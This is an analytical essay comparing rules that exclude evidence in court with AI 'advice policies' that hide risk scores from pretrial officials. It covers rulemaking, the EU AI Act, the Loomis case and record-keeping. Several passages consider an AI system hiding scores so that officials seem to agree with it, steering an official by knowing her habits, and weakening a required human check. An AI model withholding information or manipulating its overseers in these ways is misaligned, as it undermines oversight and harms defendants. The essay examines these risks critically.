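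An advice policy would have trouble applying the last of these exceptions for her. If a defendant's mother has just told the official that he is going into hospital on Monday, his score may now be misleading, but the system doesn't have that information. Lange's view therefore favours showing the official the score and letting her decide what to do with it. However, this relies on people noticing when they shouldn't defer. Participants in the film experiments mostly failed to notice that the AI was wrong, and in the car experiment, extra information about how the AI had reached its advice didn't help people spot its mistakes.

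The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is more optimistic about steering people with AI. In *Brave New World?* (2025), he defends "choice engines", AI systems that would give consumers missing information and help them overcome their biases. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that such systems can respect a liberal commitment to freedom of choice. That defence doesn't extend to advice that an official can't see, because she can reject a recommendation or change a default but can't use a score that the system never shows her.

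Koralus objects that personalised nudges are hard for the public to criticise. If one person sees a warning about sugary drinks and another doesn't, they have no shared experience of the policy to discuss, and a notice that an AI "may contain nudges in the public interest" would be about as useful as a cookie banner. Officials would have the same difficulty if an AI hid information from them in different cases. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* argues, in reply to Sunstein, that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. An official who usually gets good results may stop wondering what the system leaves out.

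### Applying the philosophers' tests

Ahlstrom-Vij's burden-of-proof condition requires evidence that everyone affected is likely to benefit compared with the alternatives. Designers of AI systems can gather this evidence by running trials, which courts can seldom do. But a trial that compares an advice policy only with constant advice doesn't show that the policy is better than a clear warning or a short delay. If experts improve in the trial and novices get worse, the agency can't claim that everyone is likely to benefit, though it could still use the policy for the experts alone.

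The alignment condition is harder to meet. Accuracy and saving time may both favour hiding a score, but the official has to answer for the decision, so she has a claim to see what bears on it. The defendant may also want her to see a score that would help him. These reasons count against hiding the score, so the condition fails even if the gain in accuracy is large. An agency would then have to follow Bullock and weigh the gain against them. They are much weaker if the official can open the hidden score.

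Epistemic spillovers are another problem. Suppose a man's file looks harmless but the program gives him an 85% risk of missing court. The high score might prompt the official to check the file and discover that the database has confused him with somebody else. A policy trained only to improve her risk estimates would hide the score if officials usually overreacted to such surprises, and nobody would look for the mistake. Spillovers matter more here than in the trials Joshi discusses, because an official will face similar cases later and may repeat a mistake she never learned about.

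### Milder alternatives to withholding

Some designs leave the advice available but make people think before they accept it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes this approach, which includes a technique called cognitive forcing. For example, a system might require an official to enter her own estimate before seeing the program's. Mishra and colleagues cite evidence that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance but takes more effort.

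Delaying advice in this way may not be enough. Noti and Chen's participants all made a first estimate on their own, and selective advice still worked slightly better than constant advice.

A warning can correct a specific mistake. Many risk scores already include past convictions, which the official can also read in the file. If the convictions should double the odds but she counts them twice, once from the file and once through the score, her final odds will be twice as high as they should be. The screen could display a note that the score already includes the defendant's record. Joshi suggests something similar for misleading scientific findings. In the earlier example, the screen could show that the weak warning should raise a 20% risk only to about 27%.

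Instructions to disregard evidence have often failed with jurors, so an agency would need to test whether such messages work. They might, because mock jurors did ignore evidence when the judge told them it was unreliable, and giving advice less weight should be easier than forgetting it altogether.

Explanations seem less promising for helping people catch errors. In the car experiment, the explanations improved accuracy, but they also made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Following it more often helped only because it was right 75% of the time.

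Giving people a stake in accuracy helps somewhat. In one of the film experiments, Marcoccia and colleagues reminded some participants before every question that a right answer would earn them money and a wrong one would cost them. These participants asked for AI advice on 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for those with nothing at stake, and got 16% right instead of 11%. But they still declined to answer far less often than people without AI. Professionals already have much more at stake than a few cents, so adding an incentive might change their behaviour less.

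*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) recommends research on displays that let people examine the evidence behind an AI's claims when they want to, but it leaves open how much extra effort a system should impose on them. One answer is to let them decide, since *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) argues that paternalistic AI is easier to justify when people set up the restriction themselves and limit its duration and scope, as when someone installs blocking software on a computer before going out drinking.

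An official could similarly ask the system to hide scores in routine cases for a month, or until she has written down her own reasons. Because she has agreed to this, it isn't epistemic paternalism towards her. The defendants haven't agreed to it, so the agency would still need to check that her decisions don't get worse.

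## Who writes the rules on withholding, and can the public read them?

An American rule of evidence takes about three years to change, and during that time anyone can read the proposal and object to it. The developer or agency behind an AI system can set the system's advice policy in private and change it with the next software update. Publishing the policy would make it more like a rule of evidence, but some policies stop working once people know them, and others aren't written down.

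### From draft to rule

Under the Rules Enabling Act of 1934, the U.S. Supreme Court makes rules for the federal courts, and Congress can stop them. Most of the work happens in the Judicial Conference, the courts' policy-making body, which the Chief Justice leads. Its Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafts a change, and its Standing Committee decides whether to publish the draft for comment. Both committees later vote on a final version, and the Conference decides whether to send it to the Court. As the Conference explained when it published its 2025 proposals, a change that the Court adopts and sends to Congress by May 1 takes effect on December 1 unless Congress acts.

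U.S. Courts' *Pending Rules and Forms Amendments* says that all this generally takes about three years. The hearsay amendment that took effect in December 2026 was a little quicker:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Publication for comment | August 2024 |
| Advisory committee's report | May 2025 |
| Standing Committee's report to the Judicial Conference | September 2025 |
| Proposal goes to the U.S. Supreme Court | October 2025 |
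| Chief Justice sends the adopted rule to Congress | April 2026 |
| Rule takes effect | December 2026 |

Outsiders can follow most of these steps. For example, anyone may comment until February 15, 2027, on a proposal to state in Rule 104 how sure a judge must be of the facts that make evidence admissible. The comments become part of a public record, and people can also ask to testify (U.S. Courts, 2026). The public may watch the advisory committee's meetings but not take part, and the Judicial Conference promised to post the papers for the May 2026 meeting at least a week ahead. The published papers run to 355 pages and include letters about AI evidence from the Justice Department and the federal public defenders (Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, 2026).

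### Rule 609 and a late objection

A proposed amendment to Rule 609 would make it harder to tell jurors about a testifying defendant's past crimes. Unless the crime involved dishonesty, a judge could admit the conviction only if its value as evidence substantially outweighed the prejudice to the defendant. The current rule requires only that it outweigh the prejudice. Under the amendment, a judge who thought an earlier burglary conviction slightly more useful than harmful would have to keep it out.

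Jesse Furman, the federal judge who chairs the advisory committee, gives its reasons in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The committee read the case law and found that many courts had misapplied the existing test, admitting convictions that were inflammatory or resembled the new charge. Appeals seldom corrected these errors, because a defendant can appeal such a ruling only if he testifies. The committee had already rejected bolder proposals, including one to abolish the rule.

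Of the 15 public comments on the amendment, 14 strongly supported it and one objected only to how it counted the age of a conviction. The American Association for Justice, a national group of trial lawyers, supported the amendment in *Proposed Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 609* (2026) and asked for two edits to the explanatory note. In May 2026 the advisory committee approved the amendment by 7 votes to 2, with the Justice Department in favour. The Standing Committee, where the department also has a seat, then backed it unanimously and sent it to the Judicial Conference for its September session.

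Law360's *New Rule On Invoking Defendant's Past Convictions Hits Snag* reported that the Conference's "senior executive arm" had intervened and that the Justice Department had abruptly withdrawn its support for the rule. The public had commented months earlier and had no further formal chance to respond.

*Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026) describes another late objection like the one to Rule 609, this time to a rule about groups that file briefs in other people's appeals. The Judicial Conference had already approved that rule and sent it to the U.S. Supreme Court when its Executive Committee objected that one provision could harm the privacy of the groups' new members. The rules committees withdrew the package, removed the provision, and decided they didn't need to ask for comments again. This process was less open than the official outline suggests,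 but anyone can now read what the objection was and what changed.

### Rule 707 and AI evidence

Suppose a police employee runs a photograph through a face-recognition program and reports a match without knowing how the program works. If a human expert offered the same conclusion, Rule 702 would require the expert's methods to be reliable. But Rule 702 doesn't clearly cover the program's output when no expert testifies. The advisory committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would apply the same standards to that output.

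The committee published a draft of Rule 707 in August 2025. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that about 400 letters arrived on a dozen proposed rules, none more prominent than Rule 707. More than 70 of the written comments addressed it. A few commenters thought there was no problem to solve yet, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association replied that courts were already seeing machine-generated evidence, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether a party should always need an expert or whether unbiased tests of the program could be enough.

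In May 2026 the committee held the rule back and kept working on it. Its new draft covers "artificial intelligence" instead of anything a machine generates. It would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, but would let a judge accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. The side offering the evidence would also have to notify the other side in time for it to respond. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that it would be more than three years before any version could take effect.

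The committee planned a symposium for October 2026 on whether courts need either Rule 707 or a separate draft rule on deepfakes. LCJ, a group that represents companies and their lawyers, proposed questions for it in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. The committee's meeting was due in Boston on October 15, according to PRIA's *Evidence Rules Advisors Schedule Boston October Gathering*. A day later, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reported warnings from OpenAI and Meta about fake evidence, though courts had seen few cases. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI project. It attributed this to concerns about the burden on lawyers, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty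 of defining AI.

Even if Rule 707 is adopted, it won't govern the pretrial official's risk score, because the federal rules of evidence mostly don't apply to bail decisions. She and her agency would need rules from somewhere else. The three-year process would also be too slow for software that changes every few months. It gives critics time to find faults in a draft, but it has left courts with no special rule for AI evidence in the meantime.

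### Limits of the law's openness

The people who write evidence rules are nearly all lawyers. The rules committee rosters from U.S. Courts (2026) list judges, practising lawyers and law professors, and most of the speakers at the hearings on the 2025 proposals were lawyers too. Fifteen comments is a small number for a rule that affects any defendant with a record who is deciding whether to testify. Former jurors know something about how jurors treat a criminal record, but they have no seat on the committees.

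Congress can correct this, though not always in the way the committees' critics would like. It wrote Rules 413 and 414 itself, over the Judicial Conference's objections, to let jurors hear about a defendant's other sexual offences. Voters can hold members of Congress responsible for that choice.

Publishing a rule also doesn't let people predict how a judge will apply it. Under Rule 403, a judge weighs whether unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the value of the evidence, but the rule gives no scale for either. If twelve judges looked at the same photograph of a victim's injuries, seven might admit it and five exclude it, and all of them could be applying the rule in good faith. Knowing the rule by heart wouldn't let a lawyer predict which judges would admit the photograph.

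A trained advice policy does better on this point. A fixed version will make the same choice every time it gets the same file and the same first estimate from the official. Developers can also run it on 10,000 old cases and count what it withholds, which nobody can do with a judge.

The law has the advantage of giving judges and critics a common text to argue from. The advisory committee could say that courts were misapplying Rule 609 because it could compare their published decisions with the rule's wording and Congress's purpose. If a learned policy starts withholding a different set of scores, there may be no written rule against which anyone can check the change.

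### Choosing and updating an advice policy

Much of what matters in an advice policy is decided before training begins, when somebody chooses what counts as a good result, how much worse one kind of error is than another, whose past decisions the system should learn from and which facts it may use. In Noti and Chen's experiment, the choice of target probably made the policy more lenient. A legislature that wanted officials to detain fewer people and accept more missed court dates would have to pass a law, but a developer could produce a similar shift by changing one line of training code, perhaps without noticing.

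Training then fills in the details, and the result may be unreadable. Suppose a random forest like Noti and Chen's contains 500 decision trees, each with 30 yes-or-no questions. Even if the agency posted all 15,000 questions on its website, no official or defence lawyer could read them and say what the rule was.

Updates make the rules harder for the public to follow, because they can change which scores are hidden without changing how many. Suppose the old and new versions of a policy each hide 400 scores in the same 1,000 test cases, but only 300 of those are hidden by both. The new version shows 100 scores that the old one hid, and hides 100 that the old one showed. Officials would see something different in 200 cases, or 20%, but an agency that published only the share of scores it withheld would report no change. It would be better to run every new version on a fixed set of cases and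 publish how many choices changed, and for which groups of people.

An agency could also require a policy short enough to print, such as "hide the score if the tool has seen fewer than 50 similar cases". This would probably reduce accuracy, but perhaps by less than expected. In *Simple rules to guide expert classifications* (2020), Jongbin Jung and colleagues found that a checklist based on a defendant's age and past missed court dates did nearly as well as complex models at guiding release decisions. The checklist predicted missed court dates rather than how people respond to advice, so a developer would need to repeat the comparison for a policy on when to show advice.

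The slow and fast parts of the work could also follow different procedures. An agency might consult the public on the goal, the weight of each kind of error and the facts the policy may use, then let engineers retrain the model within those limits. Changing the limits would require another consultation.

### What developers and agencies publish

Developers who publish anything about a decision tool usually explain how it works out its advice, but seldom explain when people will see that advice. The makers of the Public Safety Assessment, an American pretrial tool, publish the nine factors it uses and the points for each. The company behind COMPAS, another risk tool, has treated its formula as a trade secret. Even a published formula would not tell a defendant whether software had hidden his score from the official.

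Noti and Chen, Wolczynski and other researchers describe their advice policies in detail, but their papers are about experiments. The best example of a public rule for working software is California's race-blind charging law. That rule is easy to write down because it hides the same kinds of facts in every case it covers, while a policy that depends on who is reading is much harder to describe.

The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard asks public bodies to say how a tool works and what information it gives the person deciding. An agency with an advice policy could also use the part about information to say what the tool withholds. But the standard doesn't explicitly ask about withholding, so an agency could complete the record truthfully without mentioning it.

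AI companies have begun to publish general rules for their models. OpenAI's *Model Spec* says a model should not steer users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by hiding relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models treats influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a warning sign. These documents describe the companies' aims, and a model may not always comply. They also leave room for a hospital or court to build a system that uses the model but hides some of its answers.

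A short public statement can also be wrong, like the one given to participants in the 2026 abstention experiment. If an agency promised its staff that advice would appear only when it was highly valuable, the staff would need some evidence that the policy worked that way.

### The publicity principle

Philosophers have long used publicity as a test of whether a policy is fair. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is unjust if it can succeed only while the person acting keeps its principle secret. He thought that if announcing a plan would make everyone resist it, the plan must threaten them all. He added that passing the test doesn't make a plan just, because a ruler with overwhelming power can announce an unjust plan and carry it out anyway.

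John Rawls gave publicity a different role in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He asked which principles people would choose for their society if they knew that everyone would know and accept them. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein drew on Rawls in *Nudge* (2008), a book about steering people's choices without restricting them. Their publicity principle forbids a government from adopting a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its own citizens. They use it to reject subliminal advertising, even for good causes.

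These tests catch different faults. Thaler and Sunstein's is mainly about reasons. An agency might say, "We hide some scores because our trial found that officials who saw them jailed more people who would have come to court." Some people would object, but the agency could make the case. If its real reason were to stop defence lawyers from using a record of officials ignoring low scores, it couldn't defend that to the public, even if the software hid the same scores.

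Kant's test raises the question of whether withholding information still works once the public knows about it. Rule 404, which bars using past crimes to show bad character, still works fairly well. Anyone, including a future juror, can read the rule without learning whether a particular defendant has a record. A trial where the judge excluded a conviction can look just like one where there was no conviction to exclude. Jurors may still suspect a record, especially if the defendant doesn't testify.

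An official can learn much more from a blank screen. Suppose a program gives high scores to 100 of 1,000 defendants, and the agency hides 80 of those because officials tend to overreact to them. It also hides 90 of the other 900 scores. An official who knows this and sees a blank screen can work out that the chance of a high score is 47% (80 out of 170), up from 10%. If the agency hid all the high scores and nothing else, the official would know that a blank screen meant a high score.

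Suppose the agency hides the score of every defendant under 21 because the program is unreliable for young people. The official already knows each defendant's age, so she learns nothing new about the score from a blank screen. The agency can announce this rule without making it less effective. But if a rule depends on the hidden score itself, announcing it can let her infer something about the score from the blank screen.

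A learned policy may fall between the two. Even if it uses only the file and the official's own estimate, a blank screen may still suggest to her that her estimate is better than the program's, because she can't do the policy's calculations in her head. The agency should therefore test the policy on people who know about it, since officials will know about it when they use it.

### Gaming

Publishing every detail of a rule can help people get around it. The U.S. Internal Revenue Service publishes the tax code but keeps secret the formula it uses to pick returns for audit. If taxpayers knew the formula, some of them could adjust their returns to stay just below the audit threshold.

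Officials could do something similar with an advice policy. Suppose the agency announces that the system shows the risk score only when an official's first estimate is above 50%. An official who dislikes the program could enter 49% every time and never see a score. Keeping the rule secret wouldn't prevent this for long, because she would notice the pattern after a few dozen cases. Showing the score in a random tenth of cases would be a better defence, and the agency could announce that too.

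Disclosing the policy does more harm when people can change the information it uses. A defendant can't make himself older or delete a conviction, but an official can alter her estimate, and a company that earns money each time its score appears could adjust the score to pass a published threshold. The agency therefore has a better reason to keep that threshold secret than to hide that the policy uses age.

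Evidence law shows that a rule can survive a good deal of gaming. Lawyers know Rule 404 well and regularly look for a purpose other than proving character that will let them introduce a past crime. Judges have to decide whether that purpose is genuine, and their discretion makes the rule harder to exploit but also less clear and predictable.

Some secrecy can pass a publicity test. Most drivers know that the police use unmarked cars and could accept that practice without knowing where the cars are. Similarly, an agency could publish a withholding policy's goal, the facts it uses and its results, and say that it is keeping certain thresholds secret. An outside auditor could check those thresholds. This argument doesn't justify hiding the policy's existence, since people can't accept a practice they have never heard of.

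### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a general law on these questions. It places the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which include many that help courts interpret facts or apply the law. A tool that helps a European judge decide whether to release a suspect would very probably count as high-risk.

Article 13 requires the provider of such a system to make it clear enough that the organisation using it can interpret the output. The provider must also supply instructions covering the system's capabilities and limits, including its accuracy, and any changes the provider has planned. An advice policy affects what the system can be relied on to show, so the instructions should probably describe it. But these instructions go to the court or agency, and Article 13 doesn't require anyone to give them to the public.

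Article 14 requires the system's design to let the people who oversee it understand its limits, interpret its output and decide to disregard or override that output. The design must also let them stay aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a tendency to rely too much on a system's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

Article 14 is meant to make the official aware that she may trust a score too much. An advice policy is meant to reduce the same danger by withholding the score, and the Act doesn't address whether this is allowed. Withholding the score keeps her from relying on it too heavily, but also from interpreting or overriding it. A provider would be in a stronger position if she knew about the policy and could choose to see the scores it withheld.

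These duties were set to apply from August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them until December 2, 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as those in courts, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as many medical devices.

Providers of most of the listed systems will also have to register them in an EU database, with a short description of the information each system uses and how it works. The public will be able to search most of the entries, but systems for police, migration and border control will go into a closed section that only the European Commission and certain national authorities can read.

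## Who can see and contest what was withheld in a particular case?

Jurors don't know what a judge has excluded from a trial, but the defendant and the prosecutor do. Both can argue about the evidence before the judge rules, and a convicted defendant can usually ask a higher court to review the ruling. If an AI system hides a person's risk score from an official, that person may never learn that the score existed. Courts protect people less than this outline suggests, but most advice policies would offer no protection unless someone added it.

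### One exclusion, step by step

A man is charged with burgling a flat. He wants a neighbour to testify that the building's former caretaker kept a key and once stole from another tenant. The prosecutor thinks this testimony will only confuse the jurors, so before the trial she files a motion in limine, a request that the judge exclude it. The defence lawyer can read the motion and oppose it.

The judge hears both sides where the jurors can't listen. If the defendant needs to testify about the dispute, Rule 104 protects him from questions about the rest of the case while he does so. The judge then decides that the risk of confusion substantially outweighs the value of the neighbour's evidence, and excludes it.

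The defence lawyer now makes an offer of proof, which puts on record what the jurors would have heard. He can summarise the testimony, or the judge can have the neighbour answer questions while the jurors are out of the room. Under Rule 103, as printed by the House Judiciary Committee, a party who wants to appeal an exclusion must generally make such an offer. A party who wants to appeal a decision to admit evidence must have objected promptly and given a specific reason. State courts often have similar requirements. The UNC School of Government's *Rulings on Evidence* (2021) explains those in North Carolina.

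Later events in the trial can change what the jurors hear. Suppose the prosecutor plays part of a police interview in which the defendant admits he was in the building that night. If fairness requires it, Rule 106 lets his lawyer insist that jurors also hear the next sentence, in which he says he was visiting his sister. If the prosecutor tells jurors that nobody else had a key, she may "open the door" to the evidence about the caretaker, because jurors would otherwise be left with a false impression she created.

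The parties can have these protections even when the public can't watch. For example, before a federal judge admits evidence about an alleged victim's sexual history, Rule 412 requires a private hearing, and the record normally stays sealed. But the victim and both parties have a right to attend and be heard.

### Why many rulings escape review

If the jury convicts the man, he can appeal the exclusion of the neighbour's testimony. The higher court generally defers to the trial judge unless the ruling was unreasonable or rested on a legal mistake. Where reasonable judges would disagree, it may well uphold a decision to admit or exclude the testimony, even if it would have decided differently.

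Even if a ruling was clearly mistaken, Rule 103 allows a party to complain of the error only if it affected a "substantial right", and courts let a verdict stand when they consider the error harmless. If police found the stolen jewellery in the defendant's car and his fingerprints on the safe, the court could conclude that the neighbour's evidence would have made no difference.

Defendants with criminal records face another obstacle. In *Luce v. United States* (1984), a man charged with cocaine offences asked the trial judge to exclude evidence of an earlier drug conviction if he testified. The judge was prepared to do so if the man testified only about why he had tried to flee from the police, but not if he denied any past involvement with drugs. The man didn't testify, and the jury convicted him. The U.S. Supreme Court held that he couldn't appeal the ruling because he hadn't testified.

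Chief Justice Burger reasoned that an appeal court couldn't weigh the defendant's prior conviction against testimony the defendant never gave. It also couldn't know whether the judge would have changed his mind, whether the prosecutor would have used the conviction, or whether the defendant had stayed silent for some other reason. If the court presumed that a mistaken ruling had kept a defendant from testifying, it could hardly call the mistake harmless, so almost every such mistake would lead to a reversal.

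These are real difficulties, but the result is that a defendant must risk letting jurors hear about his record before he can argue on appeal that they shouldn't have. Suppose juries would convict him 60% of the time if he stayed silent and 70% of the time if he testified and they learned of his record. Even if an appeal court threw out one in ten of those convictions for good, testifying would leave him with a 63% chance of a lasting conviction, so he would do better to stay silent. No higher court would then examine the ruling.

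Justice Brennan agreed with the decision on the understanding that it covered only rulings about past convictions under Rule 609. Lower courts have applied it more broadly. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has applied it to rulings about other conduct that might make a witness seem dishonest, and a list of cases in the Wisconsin Law Journal (2002) includes objections under Rules 403 and 404. The U.S. Supreme Court also held in *Ohler v. United States* (2000) that a defendant who tells jurors about her own conviction first, to lessen its impact, can't then appeal the ruling allowing the prosecutor to reveal it.

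### The same steps with an advice policy

Nobody has to file a motion before an AI system hides a score from the pretrial official. She enters her estimate, the policy makes its choice, and her screen either shows the score or stays blank. If the agency discloses nothing about individual cases, the people involved are in these positions before the decision:

| | Jurors | Defendant and prosecutor in court | Official | Defendant facing the policy |
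|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do they know something is missing? | Usually not | Yes | Only if she understands the blank screen | No |
| Do they know what it is? | No | Yes | No | No |
| Can they object in time? | No | Yes | Only if the system lets her ask for it | No |

The official knows about as much as a juror does about what was withheld, but nobody involved in her decision has the role that lawyers have in court. If the hidden score is low, the defendant has the strongest reason to object but the least chance of finding out about it.

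The rules on completeness and opening the door show why it matters that a lawyer knows what was withheld. Suppose the program produces two scores, one for missing court and one for committing a new crime, and the policy shows the official only the first, which is high. In court, a lawyer could argue that fairness requires showing the second score too. Or suppose the official writes in her notes, "No warning appeared, so the program must agree with me", when the policy hid the score for another reason. A lawyer who knew this could argue that the blank screen had misled her and that she should now see the score, but if no lawyer knows, her mistake goes uncorrected.

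Noti and Chen kept data on every prediction in their study, but a working system could compute a score, hide it and then delete it, leaving no record to check afterwards. They acknowledge that the study doesn't deal with transparency beyond a high-level explanation of the algorithm.

### Loomis and the right to answer a score

In the best-known American case on risk scores with a secret formula, the judge saw the scores themselves. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to trying to flee a police officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included risk scores from COMPAS, a tool whose developer keeps its formula secret. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk scores. He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

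In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge a score without knowing how the program had calculated it. He relied on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which the U.S. Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had used part of a confidential report that the defence never saw. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the comparison because Loomis and the judge had the same scores in front of them. Loomis could also check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal history that came with the scores, and argue that other facts showed the scores were wrong.

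The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. A score can't be the deciding factor in a sentence, and any report that includes one must warn the judge about four things:

- the developer has kept the formula secret;
- nobody had yet validated the program on people in Wisconsin;
- some studies suggest that it rates minority offenders too harshly;
- such tools need regular checking as populations change.

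In EPIC's *Wisconsin Supreme Court Upholds Use of Sentencing Algorithms, But Recognizes Risks* (2016), law professor Danielle Citron is quoted as saying that the court had too much faith in the program, because people tend to rely on automated decisions even when they suspect a malfunction. Judges are also warned that the score may be wrong, but not by how much or in which direction. Chan (2024) criticises the court for letting trade secrecy prevail despite what was at stake for Loomis. The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case in June 2017, according to SCOTUSblog's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

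Some later courts have been more open to challenges to secret software. In 2017 a federal judge in Texas allowed Houston teachers to pursue a claim that their school district had denied them due process by rating them with a formula they couldn't check. In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court ordered that a defendant's experts be allowed to examine the source code of a DNA analysis program, under conditions that protected its developer's secrets.

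All these people were challenging results that somebody had used against them. But if neither the judge nor the defendant saw the score, the judge hasn't relied on secret information, so *Gardner* may not help. A defendant with a low score has still lost evidence in his favour, and he would find it hard to prove that the judge's seeing it would have changed the outcome, especially as appeal courts defer to sentencing judges. In Loomis's case, the trial judge said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS.

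The reasoning in *Loomis* nevertheless counts against hiding scores from judges. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed COMPAS partly because it wanted sentencing judges to have as much information as possible. It let them see a questionable score with warnings, whereas an advice policy would withhold it.

European law may have a similar gap. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some important decisions made on the basis of a high-risk system's output. An agency could argue that an official who never saw the output didn't decide on the basis of it. The policy's choice to show nothing is probably better read as an output too, but the Act doesn't settle this.

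### When the witness is also the gatekeeper

Rule 605 bars a judge from testifying at a trial she is presiding over. Otherwise, she could testify that she saw the defendant run from the building and then rule on whether jurors should hear that testimony. Rule 614 lets a judge call and question other witnesses, but both sides may cross-examine anyone she calls.

A single AI system can both produce advice and decide when to show it, as Wolczynski and colleagues' adviser does. Noti and Chen kept the risk algorithm separate from the advice policy, so they could measure how much the policy contributed. With a combined model, an agency might see results improve without knowing whether the scores had become more accurate or more persuasive.

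Two separate models can still serve the same interest if one company builds both. Suppose the company's contract depends on how often officials agree with the scores they see, and officials would accept 800 of 1,000 scores. If the policy hides 150 of the 200 they would reject, they accept 800 of the 850 they see, and the agreement rate rises from 80% to 94%. The scores are no better than before, and some of the hidden ones may have been right.

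A judge's salary doesn't depend on which evidence she admits. To get a comparable separation, an agency would have to put the advice policy in a separate program and also give control of it to people who don't profit from the scores.

### A judge who polls the jury

A judge also normally rules on evidence without knowing which way the jurors are leaning, whereas an advice policy may have access to the official's first answer before it selects what to show her.

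Federal judges may not ask a deadlocked jury how its votes are split. In *Brasfield v. United States* (1926), a trial judge asked this and learned that the jurors were split nine to three, but not which side had the majority. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the convictions because such a question tends to put pressure on jurors. Not every state follows this rule. In a decision in the Caselaw Access Project, a North Carolina court refused to overturn a conviction on this ground. In an opinion on NMOneSource, a New Mexico court named Michigan as the only other state to have treated the rule as constitutional.

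Suppose a judge goes further and, before the jurors retire, secretly finds out how each would vote. If they lean towards what she thinks is the wrong verdict, she admits evidence she would otherwise have excluded. The jurors don't know about the poll, so it puts no pressure on them, but the practice still seems clearly wrong.

A judge who admits extra evidence when the jury leans against her view might make verdicts more accurate. Suppose that she and the jury disagree in 100 trials, and she is right in 60. When she admits the extra evidence, 70% of the juries switch to her side, whether or not she is right. Juries then reach the right verdict in 54 trials (42 in which she was right and they switched, and 12 in which she was wrong and they didn't), up from 40. But her view now prevails in 70 of the 100 trials, although the law gave those decisions to the jury. If she had been right in only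 40, admitting the evidence would have cut the number of right verdicts from 60 to 46.

The poll is also unfair to the defendant, because a better defence makes the jurors more likely to hear about his criminal record. If his lawyer persuades them that he is innocent, the judge may respond by telling them about his old burglary conviction.

The comparison is a serious objection to using an advice policy where the law calls for a person's independent decision. If a legislature requires a human official as a check on the risk program, a policy that responds only when she disagrees with the program weakens that check. This can happen even if every score she sees is accurate, because the policy shows her the case against her own view whenever it predicts she is wrong, and nothing otherwise.

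An official differs from a jury, though, because her agency already trains and supervises her, and it may reasonably care more about accurate decisions than about her independence. Researchers can also compare a policy's choices with what defendants later did, at least for those whom courts released, whereas a judge who polled jurors would rely on her own opinion of the right verdict. A policy that corrected harsh and lenient estimates equally well could also be fairer to defendants than the secret poll.

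Giving the policy access to an official's first estimate also helps to answer Joshi and Simpson's objection that people who withhold information know too little about those they are trying to help. The estimate is some evidence of what this official thinks of this case, whereas a judge has to guess how an unknown group of jurors will treat an old conviction.

If a policy for showing officials the program's risk score is based only on the case file and the official's own estimate, it can't account for the reasons behind that estimate. Suppose two officials both put a defendant's risk at 20%. One overlooked two missed court dates in his file, while the other noticed them but has just confirmed with the defendant's new employer that he will have the day of the hearing off. The policy will treat both officials alike, though the first needs the program's high score far more than the second does.

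Noti and Chen suggest that future systems could ask people questions, study their past behaviour or measure how confident and engaged they are. This would answer more of the objection. But a system that knew an official's habits so well could also steer her more effectively towards a bad decision, so outside checks on the gatekeeper would become more important.

### What a comparable safeguard would need

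No one can contest what was withheld without a record of it. When a witness uses a document to refresh her memory, Rule 612 allows the judge to remove unrelated parts before the other side sees it. If anyone objects to the removal, the court must keep the removed parts for the record. An agency could likewise keep hidden advice in a log. For each case, the log would need to include the score, the official's first and final answers, what the policy did, and the policy's version. A log of only what appeared on the screen would omit the hidden advice, which is what a defendant would want to challenge.

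American companies have a new reason to keep such records. *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes a memo of December 3, 2026, in which the U.S. Justice Department told federal prosecutors to consider whether a company's records give a reliable account of what its AI system did and of the human instructions and decisions around it. The memo creates no new legal duty, and it concerns how prosecutors assess companies, so it wouldn't give a defendant a right to see his hidden score.

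People also need to know that information may have been withheld before they can ask for it. According to Law360's *NY Court Officials Must Disclose Secret Guidance To Judges*, New York's court administrators spent years resisting the release of memos that told judges how to interpret the law, until a state appeals court ordered them to hand over a batch. Nobody could sue for the memos until someone learned that they existed. An agency could avoid a similar fight by telling every defendant that its system may hide scores and how to find out whether it hid theirs.

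The system might also let the official open a hidden score after she had written down her decision and reasons, and then change her decision if she explained why. If she opened every score, she would in effect get constant advice, which worked only slightly worse than selective advice in Noti and Chen's experiment.

Access for defendants is harder to arrange. Suppose the system hides 60 low scores and 40 high ones, but lets each defendant see his score and decide whether to show it to the official. Those with low scores will show them. The official will realise that a defendant who shows nothing probably has a high score, so the policy will no longer hide much from her. Courts avoid this problem because a judge controls what the parties may tell the jurors.

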